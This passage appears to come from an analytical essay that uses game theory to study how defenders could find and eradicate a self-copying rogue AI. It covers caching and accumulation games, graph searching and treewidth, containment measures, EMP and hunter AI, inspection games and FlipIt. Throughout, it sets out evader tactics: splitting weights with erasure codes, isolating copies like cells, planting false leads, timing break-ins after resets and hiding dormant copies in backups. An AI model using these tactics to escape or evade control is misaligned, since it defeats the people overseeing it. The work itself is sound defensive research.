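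The chance falls much more slowly than it would if she had to win three unrelated games. With a 30% chance in each, she would win all three less than 3% of the time. Zólomy and colleagues also proved that if she can name at least two boxes at a time, her chance never falls below some positive number, however many objects there are. The hider runs out of separate places to put them, and once she finds a box with many objects, she can keep taking objects from it. For a rogue AI, this would apply only if the number of hiding places stayed fixed while the number of copies grew.

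### Keeping enough to start again

The hider in a caching game wins if a single object survives. In an *accumulation game*, which William Ruckle and Kensaku Kikuta introduced, the hider wins only if a certain amount of its material survives. *Accumulation games on graphs* (Alpern and Fokkink, 2014) gives surviving the winter, buying a house and starting an insurrection as possible uses for the material. The nearest equivalent for an AI is its weights, if it has split them into pieces and needs enough of them to reassemble itself.

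In the one-stage version, the hider divides h units among n sites, the searcher confiscates everything at r of them, and the hider wins if at least one unit is left. Suppose there are ten sites and the searcher can search three. A hider with 1.5 units can put 0.15 at each site. The seven unsearched sites then hold 1.05 units in total, so the hider wins whichever three the searcher chooses. With these numbers of sites and searches, an even spread guarantees a win whenever h is at least 10/7, or about 1.43.

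If the hider has 1.2 units and spreads them evenly, 0.84 units are left and it always loses. It can win only by using fewer sites, and only if the searcher misses enough of them. If it puts everything at one random site, it wins 70% of the time. If it puts 0.6 units at each of two sites, both have to survive, which happens 47% of the time. The table gives the hider's chance of winning for every equal split and, for comparison, the chances of a hider with slightly more units.

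| Number of sites used | Chance with 1.2 units | Chance with 1.4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% |
| 6 | 33% | 33% |
| 7 | 18% | 71% |
| 8 | 7% | 53% |
| 9 | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The chances jump up and down because the number of sites that must survive is a whole number. With 1.4 units, for example, a hider using seven sites keeps 0.2 units at each and can lose two sites and still succeed, but a hider using six can lose only one.

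An uneven split cannot beat 70% with 1.2 units either. A search defeats the hider if it removes more than 0.2 units. The ten sites can be divided into three groups of three, with one site left over. If any such division leaves each group with 0.2 units or less, the leftover site holds at least 0.6, so every search that includes it defeats the hider. A random search of three sites includes it 30% of the time. Otherwise, every division has at least one group holding more than 0.2 units, and a random search defeats the hider at least a third of the time.

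Ruckle conjectured that, for any number of sites, searches and units, some equal division of the units among randomly chosen sites is optimal for the hider. *On Ruckle's conjecture on accumulation games* (Alpern, Fokkink and Kikuta, 2010) proves this in several cases, including all games with at most seven sites and all games in which the searcher covers exactly two sites or all but two. The general conjecture is still open, according to *On Ruckle’s conjecture for one-stage accumulation games* (Liu, 2026). Even a proof would not determine how many sites the hider should use, as *Limit theory of discrete mathematics problems* (Csóka, 2015) points out.

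Liu proves a weaker result, that over part of the range the better of two equal splits is close to optimal. The hider either puts one whole unit at each of as many sites as possible, or spreads the material much more thinly, so that every unsearched site has to hold a share. The bound on the error is of order s²/n, where s is the number of unsearched sites, so the result is useful only when the searcher covers nearly every site. With ten sites and seven unsearched, the bound is too large to be informative.

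A defender against a rogue AI is more likely to search only a small part of the possible sites. If she searches 10,000 machines out of a million, an evader that spreads its material evenly needs only about 1% more than the minimum to be sure of surviving. Losing any piece of a file normally ruins it, but the evader can use *erasure codes*, as ordinary storage systems do. These add redundant pieces so that any sufficiently large subset can rebuild the whole. In the example of ten sites, an AI could store its weights in ten pieces, each a seventh of the original size, and rebuild them from any seven. To be certain of surviving, it would need 1.43 times the original storage, compared with four times if it used complete copies.

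The saving has a drawback, because a single surviving piece is useless, whereas one surviving complete copy can restart the population. The AI also cannot run until its pieces are brought together, which produces traffic. Splitting protects the AI well against one large sweep, after which the game ends, but badly against a defender who keeps searching. If the pieces are never replaced, she only has to destroy four of the ten. If she finds each piece independently at rate λ per day, this takes (1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7)/λ days on average. At λ = 0.1 that is under five days, compared with 29 days to find ten complete copies.

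Sites may also be less separate than they look. In *Continuous Accumulation Games*, Ruckle and Kikuta consider material spread along a line, where one search covers a whole stretch. If each search covers 30% of the line, a hider with 4/3 units or more is certain to win by placing four equal piles so far apart that one search can reach only one of them. With less, the hider's best chance of winning is 75%, which it gets by putting everything at one point. On a circle, where a random arc is lost, Alpern, Fokkink and Pelekis (2012) proved in *A proof of the Kikuta–Ruckle Conjecture on cyclic caching of resources* that a finite number of equal piles is optimal. For an evader in the cloud, all the accounts with one provider could form such a stretch, so a thousand of them may give little more protection than one.

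The seeker may be active while the hider is still accumulating objects. *Special Classes of Quiet Accumulation Games* (Ruckle and Kikuta, 2003) solves a game in which the hider adds one object per turn while the seeker checks one site per turn. If there are ten sites and the hider has to keep all of its objects for three turns, it succeeds with probability 48%. If the seeker instead waited until all three objects were in place and then checked three sites at once, the hider would succeed only 29% of the time. Searching early is less effective because it cannot find objects that have not been hidden yet. Letting the hider see every site the seeker checks raises its chance from 48% to only 50%. With larger goals and more turns, the game quickly becomes too complicated to solve, and Ruckle and Kikuta doubt that a general solution is within easy reach.

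### When one copy leads to others

The harmonic formula depends on the copies being independent. In reality, an investigator who finds one copy may also find the addresses it has contacted or the account that pays for several machines. Suppose the 1,000 copies form groups, and finding any member of a group immediately gives away the rest. A group of c copies is then c times as easy to find as a single copy, and there are only N/c groups to find, so the expected time is H_(N/c)/(cλ). At λ = 0.1 this gives:

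| Copies per group | Expected time to find all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75 days |
| 2 | 34 days |
| 10 | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes |

Even pairing the copies cuts the time by more than half. If finding one copy leads to all the others, a larger population is easier to eradicate than a smaller one, because searchers have more chances to find the first copy. The 14-minute figure is too optimistic, because following up a thousand addresses takes time and the copies may flee in the meantime.

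Links are often less reliable than this. Suppose each find leads to m further copies on average. If m is below one, the chain of finds soon ends, after an average of 1/(1 − m) copies including the first, so m = 0.5 doubles the number of copies the defender gets from each independent find. If m is above one, a single find can set off a chain that uncovers a large part of the population. The mathematics is the same as for a growing population, with discoveries in place of copies. It stops applying towards the end of the search, when most links lead to copies she has already removed.

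An evader that understood this would keep its copies ignorant of each other, as a clandestine organisation does with its cells, though this would make them harder to coordinate. It could also choose what a captured copy reveals. Zólomy and colleagues show how much this choice can matter in a caching game with three boxes and three objects, in which the searcher names two boxes at a time. When both boxes contain objects, someone has to decide which one to hand over. The searcher finds everything with probability 60% if the hider decides, 63% if the choice is random, and 67% if her ally decides.

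Zólomy and colleagues also prove that telling the searcher where an object is never lowers the value of the game for her, because she can always ignore the information and follow her original plan. This argument applies to true information, but a copy could carry false addresses, and a defender who followed them would lose time. If she suspected a trap, she could ignore the addresses and keep the guarantee of her original plan.

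Links also help only in finding the copies they connect. In the example with ten hard-to-find copies, the expected time stays at about 293 days even if one find exposes all of the other 990. To shorten it, the defender needs a lead to one of the ten.

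## How many searchers guarantee that nothing survives?

The search times worked out so far are averages, and an unlucky defender may need much longer. Graph searching, which Torrence Parsons introduced in 1976, is the study of how many searchers are needed to guarantee that they catch an evader. The evader hides in a network of nodes joined by links. The searchers cannot see it, it can move as fast as it likes, and it may know their whole plan in advance.

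At the start the evader could be anywhere, so every link counts as contaminated. In Parsons's version, the searchers clear links by walking along them. A cleared link becomes contaminated again as soon as an unguarded route connects it to a contaminated one, because the evader could have returned that way. On a ring, a single searcher can walk around forever without winning, because the evader may be following her. Two searchers who start at the same node and walk in opposite directions win when they meet.

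These rules apply equally to a population that copies itself without limit. If the copies send a new copy along every unguarded route as soon as it opens, they occupy exactly the links that searchers chasing a single evader would have to treat as contaminated. A plan is therefore certain to eradicate the population if and only if it is certain to catch the evader, however many copies there were at the start. The equivalence is pessimistic in one respect, because real copies need time to spread, so a defender might be able to leave a cleared area unguarded for a short while.

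### Pathwidth and treewidth

In a later, simpler version of the rules, a searcher can land on any node and leave it again, as if by helicopter, and a link becomes clear when searchers stand on both of its ends at once. The simpler rules change the number of searchers needed by at most one. Andrea LaPaugh proved that letting a cleared link become contaminated again never reduces the number of searchers needed, so a plan that uses the fewest searchers can clear each link once and keep it clear.

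Under the simplified rules, the number of searchers needed is exactly the network's *pathwidth* plus one. Pathwidth is defined by arranging the nodes in a row of overlapping groups. Both ends of every link must appear together in at least one group, and the groups that contain a given node must be consecutive. An arrangement's width is the size of its largest group minus one, and the pathwidth is the smallest width possible. The searchers follow an arrangement of that width, occupying its groups in order, and by the time they leave a node, all its links are clear.

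For a path of five nodes, A to E, the groups are AB, BC, CD and DE. The pathwidth is 1, and two searchers are enough. They start on A and B, then the one on A moves to C while the other stays on B to guard what they have cleared.

A tree can need more searchers. For example, a tree with three arms, each two links long, joined at a central node has seven nodes and pathwidth 2, and it needs three searchers. Two searchers can clear the first arm from its tip inwards, and they could clear the last arm from the centre outwards. But to clear the outer link of the middle arm, both have to leave the centre, and the evader can then pass from the last arm into the first. Joining three such trees to a new centre raises the number of searchers needed by one, so the number grows very slowly with the size of the tree. The worst possible tree with a million nodes needs 13.

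Fewer searchers may be enough if they can see the evader. Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved in 1993 that the number needed is then the *treewidth* plus one. Treewidth is defined like pathwidth, except that the groups may form a tree instead of a row, and the groups that contain a given node must form a connected part of that tree. The evader can still move at any speed. It sees where each helicopter is about to land and can run before the landing, but not through a guarded node. The searchers occupy one group, see which branch the evader is in, and move to the next group in that direction. Every tree has treewidth 1, so two searchers are enough on a tree of any size.

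If there are too few searchers, the evader also has a winning plan. Seymour and Thomas describe it as a rule that names a safe part of the network for every possible position of the searchers, such that the evader can always get from one safe part to the next in time. On a three-by-three grid of nodes, the evader can avoid three searchers forever by running to the largest part still open. Four searchers can catch it if three occupy the middle column and the fourth lands in the middle of the evader's column, which traps the evader in a corner with both exits guarded. For any given number of searchers, every network has either such a rule for the evader or a winning plan for the searchers. The evader is already infinitely fast and fully informed, so more intelligence would help it only if it found links that are missing from the map.

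In a fully connected network, where every node is linked to every other, both widths are one less than the number of nodes. The searchers have to occupy every node at once. If any node is free, the evader can go there, and when a searcher comes for it, the evader can move to the node that searcher has just left.

The lower number for a visible evader does not apply to a population. Seeing a single evader helps because the searchers can ignore the branches it is not in, but copies that spread without limit are in every branch, so even a defender who could see them all would need pathwidth plus one searchers. Treewidth still gives a lower bound, because pathwidth is never smaller than treewidth.

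### A robber who moves one link at a time

In the game of *cops and robbers*, both sides see each other and take turns, and the robber can move along only one link per turn. A few cops are often enough to catch the robber. On a tree, one cop wins by always stepping towards the robber. On any planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing links), three cops are enough. The table gives the numbers for networks of a million nodes.

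| Network | One fast evader, visible | Fast evader, unseen, or a population | One-step robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree | 2 | up to 13 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Square grid | 1,001 | 1,001 | 2 |
| Fully connected | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Some networks need many cops even against a robber who moves one step at a time. Henri Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that a connected network of n nodes never needs more than a constant times √n cops, which would be on the order of a thousand for a million nodes. Certain networks built from finite geometries do need on the order of √n. The conjecture still appears to be open, as does the much weaker claim that n^(1−ε) cops, up to a constant factor, are always enough for some fixed ε above zero.

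The fast evader is usually the better model for software on the internet, since data can cross dozens of links in a fraction of a second. The one-step robber might fit a copy that has to break through new defences at every step, as in a well-partitioned company network. But that model has a single robber who, unlike software, leaves no copy behind when he moves.

### The widths of real networks

Exact methods can find the treewidth only of networks with up to a few dozen nodes, so Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, calculated lower and upper limits for 25 real datasets. For an upper limit, their programs remove the nodes one by one, often starting with those that have the fewest neighbours, and link the neighbours of each removed node to one another. The largest number of neighbours that any node has when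 it is removed is an upper limit on the treewidth. For a lower limit, the programs merge neighbouring nodes, which never raises the treewidth. If every node in the resulting smaller network has at least k neighbours, the treewidth of the original network is at least k.

| Network | Nodes | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| California roads | 1,965,206 | 5 | 252 |
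| Enron emails | 36,692 | 257 | 1,989 |
| Gnutella file sharing | 65,586 | 244 | 9,374 |
| Web pages (Google data) | 875,713 | 621 | 17,571 |
| LiveJournal friendships | 3,997,962 | 360 | 919,532 |

The datasets do not include a map of the internet's routers. The closest match to a rogue AI population on home devices is probably Gnutella, a network in which users' computers connected directly to each other. A defender would have to hold at least 245 of its computers at once to guarantee clearing it, and perhaps more than 9,000, or 14% of the total. The number could be higher still, because the upper limits are for treewidth and the pathwidth may be larger.

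Mathematical models of networks also suggest that large treewidths are normal. *Treewidth of Erdös-Rényi Random Graphs, Random Intersection Graphs, and Scale-Free Random Graphs* (Gao, 2009) proves that a random network with more than about 1.07 links per node almost certainly has a treewidth above some fixed fraction of its number of nodes. The same holds for networks that grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, if each new node adds more than 12 links. Searching a random network piece by piece may not help much either. *Local treewidth of random and noisy graphs with applications to stopping contagion* (2022) proves that random networks of n nodes have small parts, of around k nodes, whose treewidth is at least of order k/log n.

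Some regions of real networks are easier to search. Maniu and colleagues describe a dense core surrounded by a tree-like fringe, and found that one can often strip away much of a network while the width stays between 5 and 10. A small team could search that fringe, though it would have to keep guards where the fringe meets the core. Dense clusters might also be easier to search than their ordinary width suggests. *Partitioning the Bags of a Tree Decomposition Into Cliques* (2023) tests a measure in which nodes that are all linked to each other count for less. Some networks have a width of 10 by this measure and an estimated ordinary width of over 100. If one cloud provider could freeze a whole cluster with a single command, something like the smaller number might apply.

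A large government could field a few thousand guards. The harder problem is deciding which network to base the count on. On a map of cables and routers, most machines have only a few neighbours, but a guard on a router would have to recognise a copy in passing traffic, which may be encrypted. On a map of which machines can contact each other, the internet is much closer to fully connected, and the defender would need to guard nearly every machine at once. Graph searching also assumes that a searcher never overlooks a copy on a node she occupies. If she can miss one, as in the box games, the guarantee fails. Search alone therefore probably cannot guarantee eradication on the open internet.

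### Cutting the network

Cutting links reduces the number of searchers needed. Suppose a million machines can all contact each other, so guaranteeing that no copy survives takes a million searchers. If the defender cuts the network into 10,000 isolated segments of 100 machines, a team of 100 can clear them one after another, because no copy can get back into a cleared segment. The defender can then reconnect the cleared segments to one another. But if the defender reconnects the whole network while one segment still holds a copy, all million machines are exposed again.

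The *firefighter problem*, which Bert Hartnell posed in 1995, models how quickly a defender must make cuts to contain a spreading threat. A fire starts at one node. Each turn, the defender permanently protects a fixed number of nodes, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning node. On an infinite square grid, protecting one node per turn cannot stop the fire, but protecting two per turn can enclose it after 18 nodes have burned.

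Delay matters even more where the fire can branch more. Suppose each newly infected machine threatens three others, no machine is threatened twice, and the defender can disconnect ten per turn. If she starts when the latest wave consists of three machines, she disconnects all nine they threaten and the outbreak stops. If she starts one turn later, the wave has nine machines and threatens 27. She disconnects ten, so the next wave has 17, the one after that 41, and then 113. The defender in this problem also never clears an infected machine, so even after she contains the outbreak, she still has to eradicate it.

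Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by cost. Class 0 covers monitoring and targeted isolation, up to shutting down a single data centre. These measures cost little, but he expects incidents that extend beyond one data centre to involve many sites at once, so they would help mainly in the short period before an escaped AI spreads.

Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and cutting or partitioning networks. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days of disruption could cause severe supply-chain shocks. These measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and an AI spread over consumer devices may not depend on it.

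Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity and industrial production. It would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for imminent human disempowerment. For all three classes, he proposes that the incident should threaten about as much damage as the measure would do.

For accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. They take little political effort to prepare and are quick to reset, but in most cases they should not trigger a Class 2 shutdown because a false alarm would do too much harm. Against an AI that resists, he wants defenders to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

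Relaxing a measure earlier would undo the defender's progress, as the example of the segments shows, though perhaps not all of it. If one copy survives and the population grows at the earlier rate of 0.2 per day with no removals, it takes about 35 days to get back to an expected thousand. The defender could use that time if she detected the regrowth early. But as Gruetzemacher points out, the AI would have learned from its first failure, which could offset this advantage.

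The framework does not cover verification, which is a weakness because the decision to reopen the networks depends on it. A month without finds is very weak evidence against a copy that is hard to detect (see the section on the last copy). Gruetzemacher does name a sure method, leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, and adds that replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence. He thinks anyone would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

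### Shutdown, electromagnetic pulse and hunter AI

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the RAND Corporation, is the most detailed assessment of drastic measures. He considers only options that could have global reach and might be carried out by the United States alone at short notice. This excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks these would often be preferable when the targets are known.

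He describes three ways to shut down the internet. In one, the companies that run its backbone could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it.

Another target is the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are based in the United States. Stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mostly for people's convenience.

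The physical approach is to disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Private connections and satellites would remain, so he considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale.

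A partial shutdown might still slow the copying. At ten megabits per second, the terabyte of weights from the earlier example would take more than nine days to send. If every new copy had to come over such a connection, b could not exceed about 0.11 per day, and a modest removal rate would make the population subcritical. But copying within a data centre would continue at full speed. The shutdown would also do enormous damage, because finance, public safety and industrial control all depend on the internet, and the defenders would have to organise the eradication without it.

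The electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground. Its fast component can reach 50,000 volts per metre and induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But each detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 weapons, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless metal-sided building cuts the field tenfold, and nobody can know the real effect on computers without trying it.

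Vermeer's other objections are at least as serious. The pulse could cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear states would probably mistake the detonations for a first strike. Devices connected to long cables are the most vulnerable, so a dormant copy on an unplugged disk would be among the most likely to survive. The method therefore seems especially poor at eradicating the AI, and Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable.

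His last option is to use AI against AI. *Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would be self-copying programs that use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and delete it. In graph searching, this option is attractive because the searchers can multiply too. A hunter running on every machine at once would meet the requirement even for a fully connected network, as long as it recognised the rogue AI wherever it found it.

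Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter constrained enough to stay under human control may be too weak to win, and an unconstrained one could become a second rogue AI. The constrained hunter might make up for its limits with more computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal whatever it used. The vermin would ideally have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

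Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report similar pessimism from four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. These judgements concern an invented scenario, and they are not fully independent of the other two analyses, since Vermeer co-wrote *Infinite Potential* and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper.

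Vermeer suggests, as one example of a layered defence, sending in the hunters first and restricting the internet afterwards. Gruetzemacher would instead contain the AI first, because hunters cannot immediately cut off what it depends on, and then use them to find what is left. Graph searching supports Gruetzemacher's order, since cleared machines stay clear only if copies of the AI cannot return. But hunters also need a network to spread, so the defender would have to place them in every segment before cutting the connections between them.

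## When should defenders inspect, and does inspection deter?

A defender who cannot find every copy may still be able to contain the population. A hidden copy must act to spread or do harm, for example by breaking into another machine, and a defender who inspects that machine at the right moment can catch it. Thorough inspections take so many resources that she can carry out only a few, which makes this an inspection game.

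The theory of inspection games began with arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied how to spread a limited number of inspections over events such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications such as auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

### Two nights and one inspection

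Suppose the defender can inspect on one of two nights, and the AI can break in on either night or comply on both. The AI gains 1 if it breaks in on a night without an inspection, loses 1 if the defender catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. After the first night, it knows whether the defender has inspected. If she has, it can safely break in on the second night. If she hasn't, she will inspect on the second night, so it complies.

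Let p be the probability that she inspects on the first night. An AI that acts that night gains (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and an AI that waits gains p. These gains are equal at p = 1/3, so she can hold the AI to an average gain of 1/3. The AI can guarantee itself the same average gain by acting on the first night with probability 1/3 and otherwise waiting to see whether the second is safe, so the value of the game is 1/3.

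If the copy is expendable, the AI may lose nothing when the copy is captured. The AI then gains 1 − p by acting on the first night. The defender has to inspect with probability 1/2, and the value rises to 1/2. In general, if the AI loses b when a copy is captured, the value is 1/(2 + b).

Even the figure of 1/2 holds only if a capture ends the game. That makes sense for a state caught breaking a treaty, but a population can send another copy the next night. If one copy acts on each of the two nights, one is certain to succeed. With ten nights and three inspections, at least seven attempts succeed. The inspections still remove some copies, but they no longer deter the population from trying.

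To deter the population, the defender has to make a capture harm the copies that remain. Suppose a successful break-in adds ten copies, and a capture alerts defenders enough to prevent further attempts. If the population loses only the captured copy, b is 0.1 and its expected gain over the two nights is 4.8 copies. If clues from that copy lead defenders to 29 others, b is 3 and the expected gain falls to two copies. An evader that keeps its copies ignorant of each other therefore weakens deterrence as well as slowing the search.

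### More nights and more inspections

Let V(n, m) be the AI's expected gain from a single violation when n nights and m inspections remain. If the defender inspects tonight with probability p, the AI can expect

- (1 − p) − b·p if it acts tonight
- p·V(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p)·V(n−1, m) if it waits.

She chooses p to make these equal, and V(n, m) is the resulting amount. With no inspections left the AI gains 1, and with an inspection for every night it gains 0, so one can work up from small games to large ones. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general solution, which for a single violation is

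V(n, m) = C(n−1, m) / (C(n, m) + C(n, m−1)·b + … + C(n, 0)·b^m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m nights out of n. The table gives the AI's expected gain for three costs of capture.

| Nights | Inspections | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

If capture carries no penalty, the AI's gain is the share of nights without an inspection, and the defender should choose the nights completely at random. If capture carries a penalty, a small risk of inspection is enough to discourage a violation on any one night, so she can save her inspections for later. With one inspection and ten nights, she should use it on each of the first nine nights with equal probability and on the last with 1 + b times that probability. For b = 9, she saves it for the last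 night more than half the time. Using it early is risky because the AI can then violate on any later night without being caught.

Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material that reward the thief only once he has enough for a bomb. An AI might similarly send out its weights in three pieces that are useless until all three have left. With ten nights, three inspections and b = 0, it would succeed 29% of the time, compared with 70% if it could send everything in one night.

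Von Stengel proves that the defender doesn't need to know how many pieces have already left, because the defender's best inspection probabilities depend only on how many nights and inspections remain. The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what the violator would have gained from it.

If a violation does more harm the longer it goes undetected, the defender also wants to find it quickly. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* extends a model by Diamond in which the inspector's loss is the time between violation and detection. Suppose the defender checks everything at the end of a 30-day month and can make one surprise inspection before that. If the AI knows the inspection will be on day 15, it can stay undetected for 15 days by acting at the start of the month or just after the inspection. If she picks a random moment in the first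 19 days, with later moments more likely, she can keep the average time to detection to about 11 days (30/e), no matter when the AI acts. These figures assume that inspections never fail, but Rothenstein and Zamir also allow for missed violations and false alarms.

### Do heavier penalties deter?

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) argues that the usual reasoning for why heavier penalties should reduce violations commits the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which treats a strategic opponent as a fixed probability. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people stay in, but police respond to how often drivers speed.

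Suppose a violator gains 1 if the defender doesn't inspect and incurs a penalty P if she does. The defender loses 0.2 whenever she inspects, which prevents the harm, and loses 1 from a violation she doesn't inspect. If both sides choose at the same time, she is willing to randomise only if she expects to lose the same amount whether or not she inspects, which happens when the violator acts 20% of the time. The violator is willing to randomise only if she inspects with probability 1/(1 + P). Because the penalty affects only her probability, raising it lets her inspect less often but leaves the violation rate at 20%. Tsebelis (1990) argues that the size of the penalty doesn't affect the violation rate under a wide variety of conditions.

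The result changes if the inspector can publicly commit to an inspection probability. She announces one slightly above 1/(1 + P), and the violator complies because it would, on average, lose slightly more than it gained by violating.

| | Inspection probability | Violation rate | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once, P = 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Both choose at once, P = 9 | 10% | 20% | 0.20 |
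| She commits first, P = 1 | just over 50% | 0 | about 0.10 |
| She commits first, P = 9 | just over 10% | 0 | about 0.02 |

When the defender commits in advance, the heavier penalty cuts her loss by four fifths. But if the copies are expendable and the penalty P is zero, she can deter them only by inspecting every time. She then loses 0.2, so she gains nothing from announcing her commitment.

Michael Maschler introduced commitment into Dresher's game in 1966, and von Stengel extended his analysis to several violations. In the game with two nights, suppose the inspector prefers compliance to catching a violation, and a caught violation is half as bad for her as a missed one. If the violator's penalty for being caught is 1 and the inspector doesn't commit, a violation occurs 78% of the time. If she commits, the violator complies for as long as she has an inspection left, and a violation occurs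 33% of the time. Raising the penalty to 9 reduces the rate only from 78% to 70% without commitment, but from 33% to 9% with it. Only the inspector benefits from commitment, because the violator's average gain is the same either way.

Committing to inspections deters violations, but the commitment is hard to keep because each inspection looks like a waste once the violator complies. An inspector who then skips inspections will soon face violations again. Maschler's inspector therefore lets a device such as a roulette wheel decide when to inspect, with odds that the other side can verify. An AI company could give an outside auditor such a device, but someone would have to convince a hidden AI population that the odds were real without letting it see the draws.

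Tsebelis's claim that penalties don't matter also depends on both sides finding the equilibrium. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the claim with evolutionary game theory, in which behaviour that does well spreads through a population. Drivers and police may behave more like this. A capable AI is more likely to calculate the equilibrium, so the claim may apply better to it than to people.

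### Machines that change hands unseen

Dresher's game treats violations as separate events, but a break-in can give the AI control of a machine until the defender resets it, and she may never know that she had lost it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which either side can take control of a machine at any time by making a move, which carries a penalty. Neither side sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the machine only by moving. A player's net benefit is the fraction of time it holds the machine minus the penalties for its moves per unit of time.

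Suppose each side moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. Let the side with the cheaper move pay k0 and move at rate a0, and let the other side pay k1 and move at a lower rate a1. Between two moves of the faster side, the slower side moves with probability a1/a0 and then holds the machine for half the interval on average. It therefore holds the machine for a fraction a1/(2·a0) of the time, and the net benefits are

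- 1 − a1/(2·a0) − k0·a0 for the faster side
- a1·(1/(2·a0) − k1) for the slower side.

In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its rate. If the bracket in the second formula were positive, the slower side would speed up, and if it were negative, the slower side would stop moving. The bracket must therefore be zero, so a0 = 1/(2·k1) and the slower side's net payoff is zero. The faster side does best when the gain from moving slightly more often equals the extra cost, which gives a1 = 2·k0·a0² = k0/(2·k1²). Substituting both rates into the first formula gives the faster side a net payoff of 1 − k0/k1.

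For example, suppose a reset costs the defender a tenth of what a day's control of the machine is worth to her (k0 = 0.1), and a break-in costs the AI as much as a day's control is worth to it (k1 = 1). She then resets the machine every two days, and the AI breaks in every twenty days. The AI holds the machine 5% of the time, which just covers its costs. The defender holds it 95% of the time and spends 5% of its value on resets, for a net gain of 90% of its value. A copy that gets in lasts one day on average before the next reset. At the earlier copying rate of 0.2 per day, it would make an average of one new copy every five stays, so a population confined to machines like this one would be subcritical.

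If automated hacking reduced the AI's cost to 0.05, the AI would gain the advantage, holding the machine 75% of the time and netting 0.5 while the defender netted nothing. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the cost of resets, for instance by running software on virtual machines that defenders can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

The defender can do better still by announcing how often she will reset the machine. If she resets it slightly more often than every two days in the original example, the AI no longer gains from breaking in and stops trying. Her net benefit rises from 0.9 to almost 0.95. This works whenever the AI's cost per move is at least about 54% of hers. Below that, she does better to accept that the AI will hold the machine most of the time.

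Resets at fixed intervals are dangerous if the AI can find out when the last one happened, which it might do by checking whether a stolen password still works. It can then break in straight after each reset and hold the machine almost continuously. To deter this, the defender would have to reset more than once a day. Alternatively, she can draw the intervals from an exponential distribution, which makes a reset equally likely at every moment, so knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the AI. An average of one reset a day is then enough to make it give up, and her net payoff is 0.9.

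Van Dijk and colleagues found in simulations that the defender does better if she waits a fixed time after each reset before the random interval begins. When the AI's moves cost four times as much as hers, this raised her net benefit from 0.75 to 0.86. They do not know whether a better pattern exists.

However, an AI that gives up one machine may still hold others, or leave a dormant copy somewhere and wait until resets become less frequent. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, but the players still compete for control, which a defender can win without eradicating the population. The calculation also assumes that a reset always removes the AI, but a copy hidden in a backup could return with the restored data.

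### Several sites to watch

A defender with several sites has to decide where to inspect as well as when. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspector who watches two parties and whose inspections can miss violations. She should divide her effort between them if extra effort brings diminishing returns, but put it all on one chosen at random if it brings increasing returns. Suppose half of her effort finds a violation at a site 10% of the time, but all of it finds one 60% of the time, because the evidence makes sense only once she has read most of the logs. Splitting her effort then catches a violator at either site 10% of the time, while choosing one site at random catches it 30% of the time.

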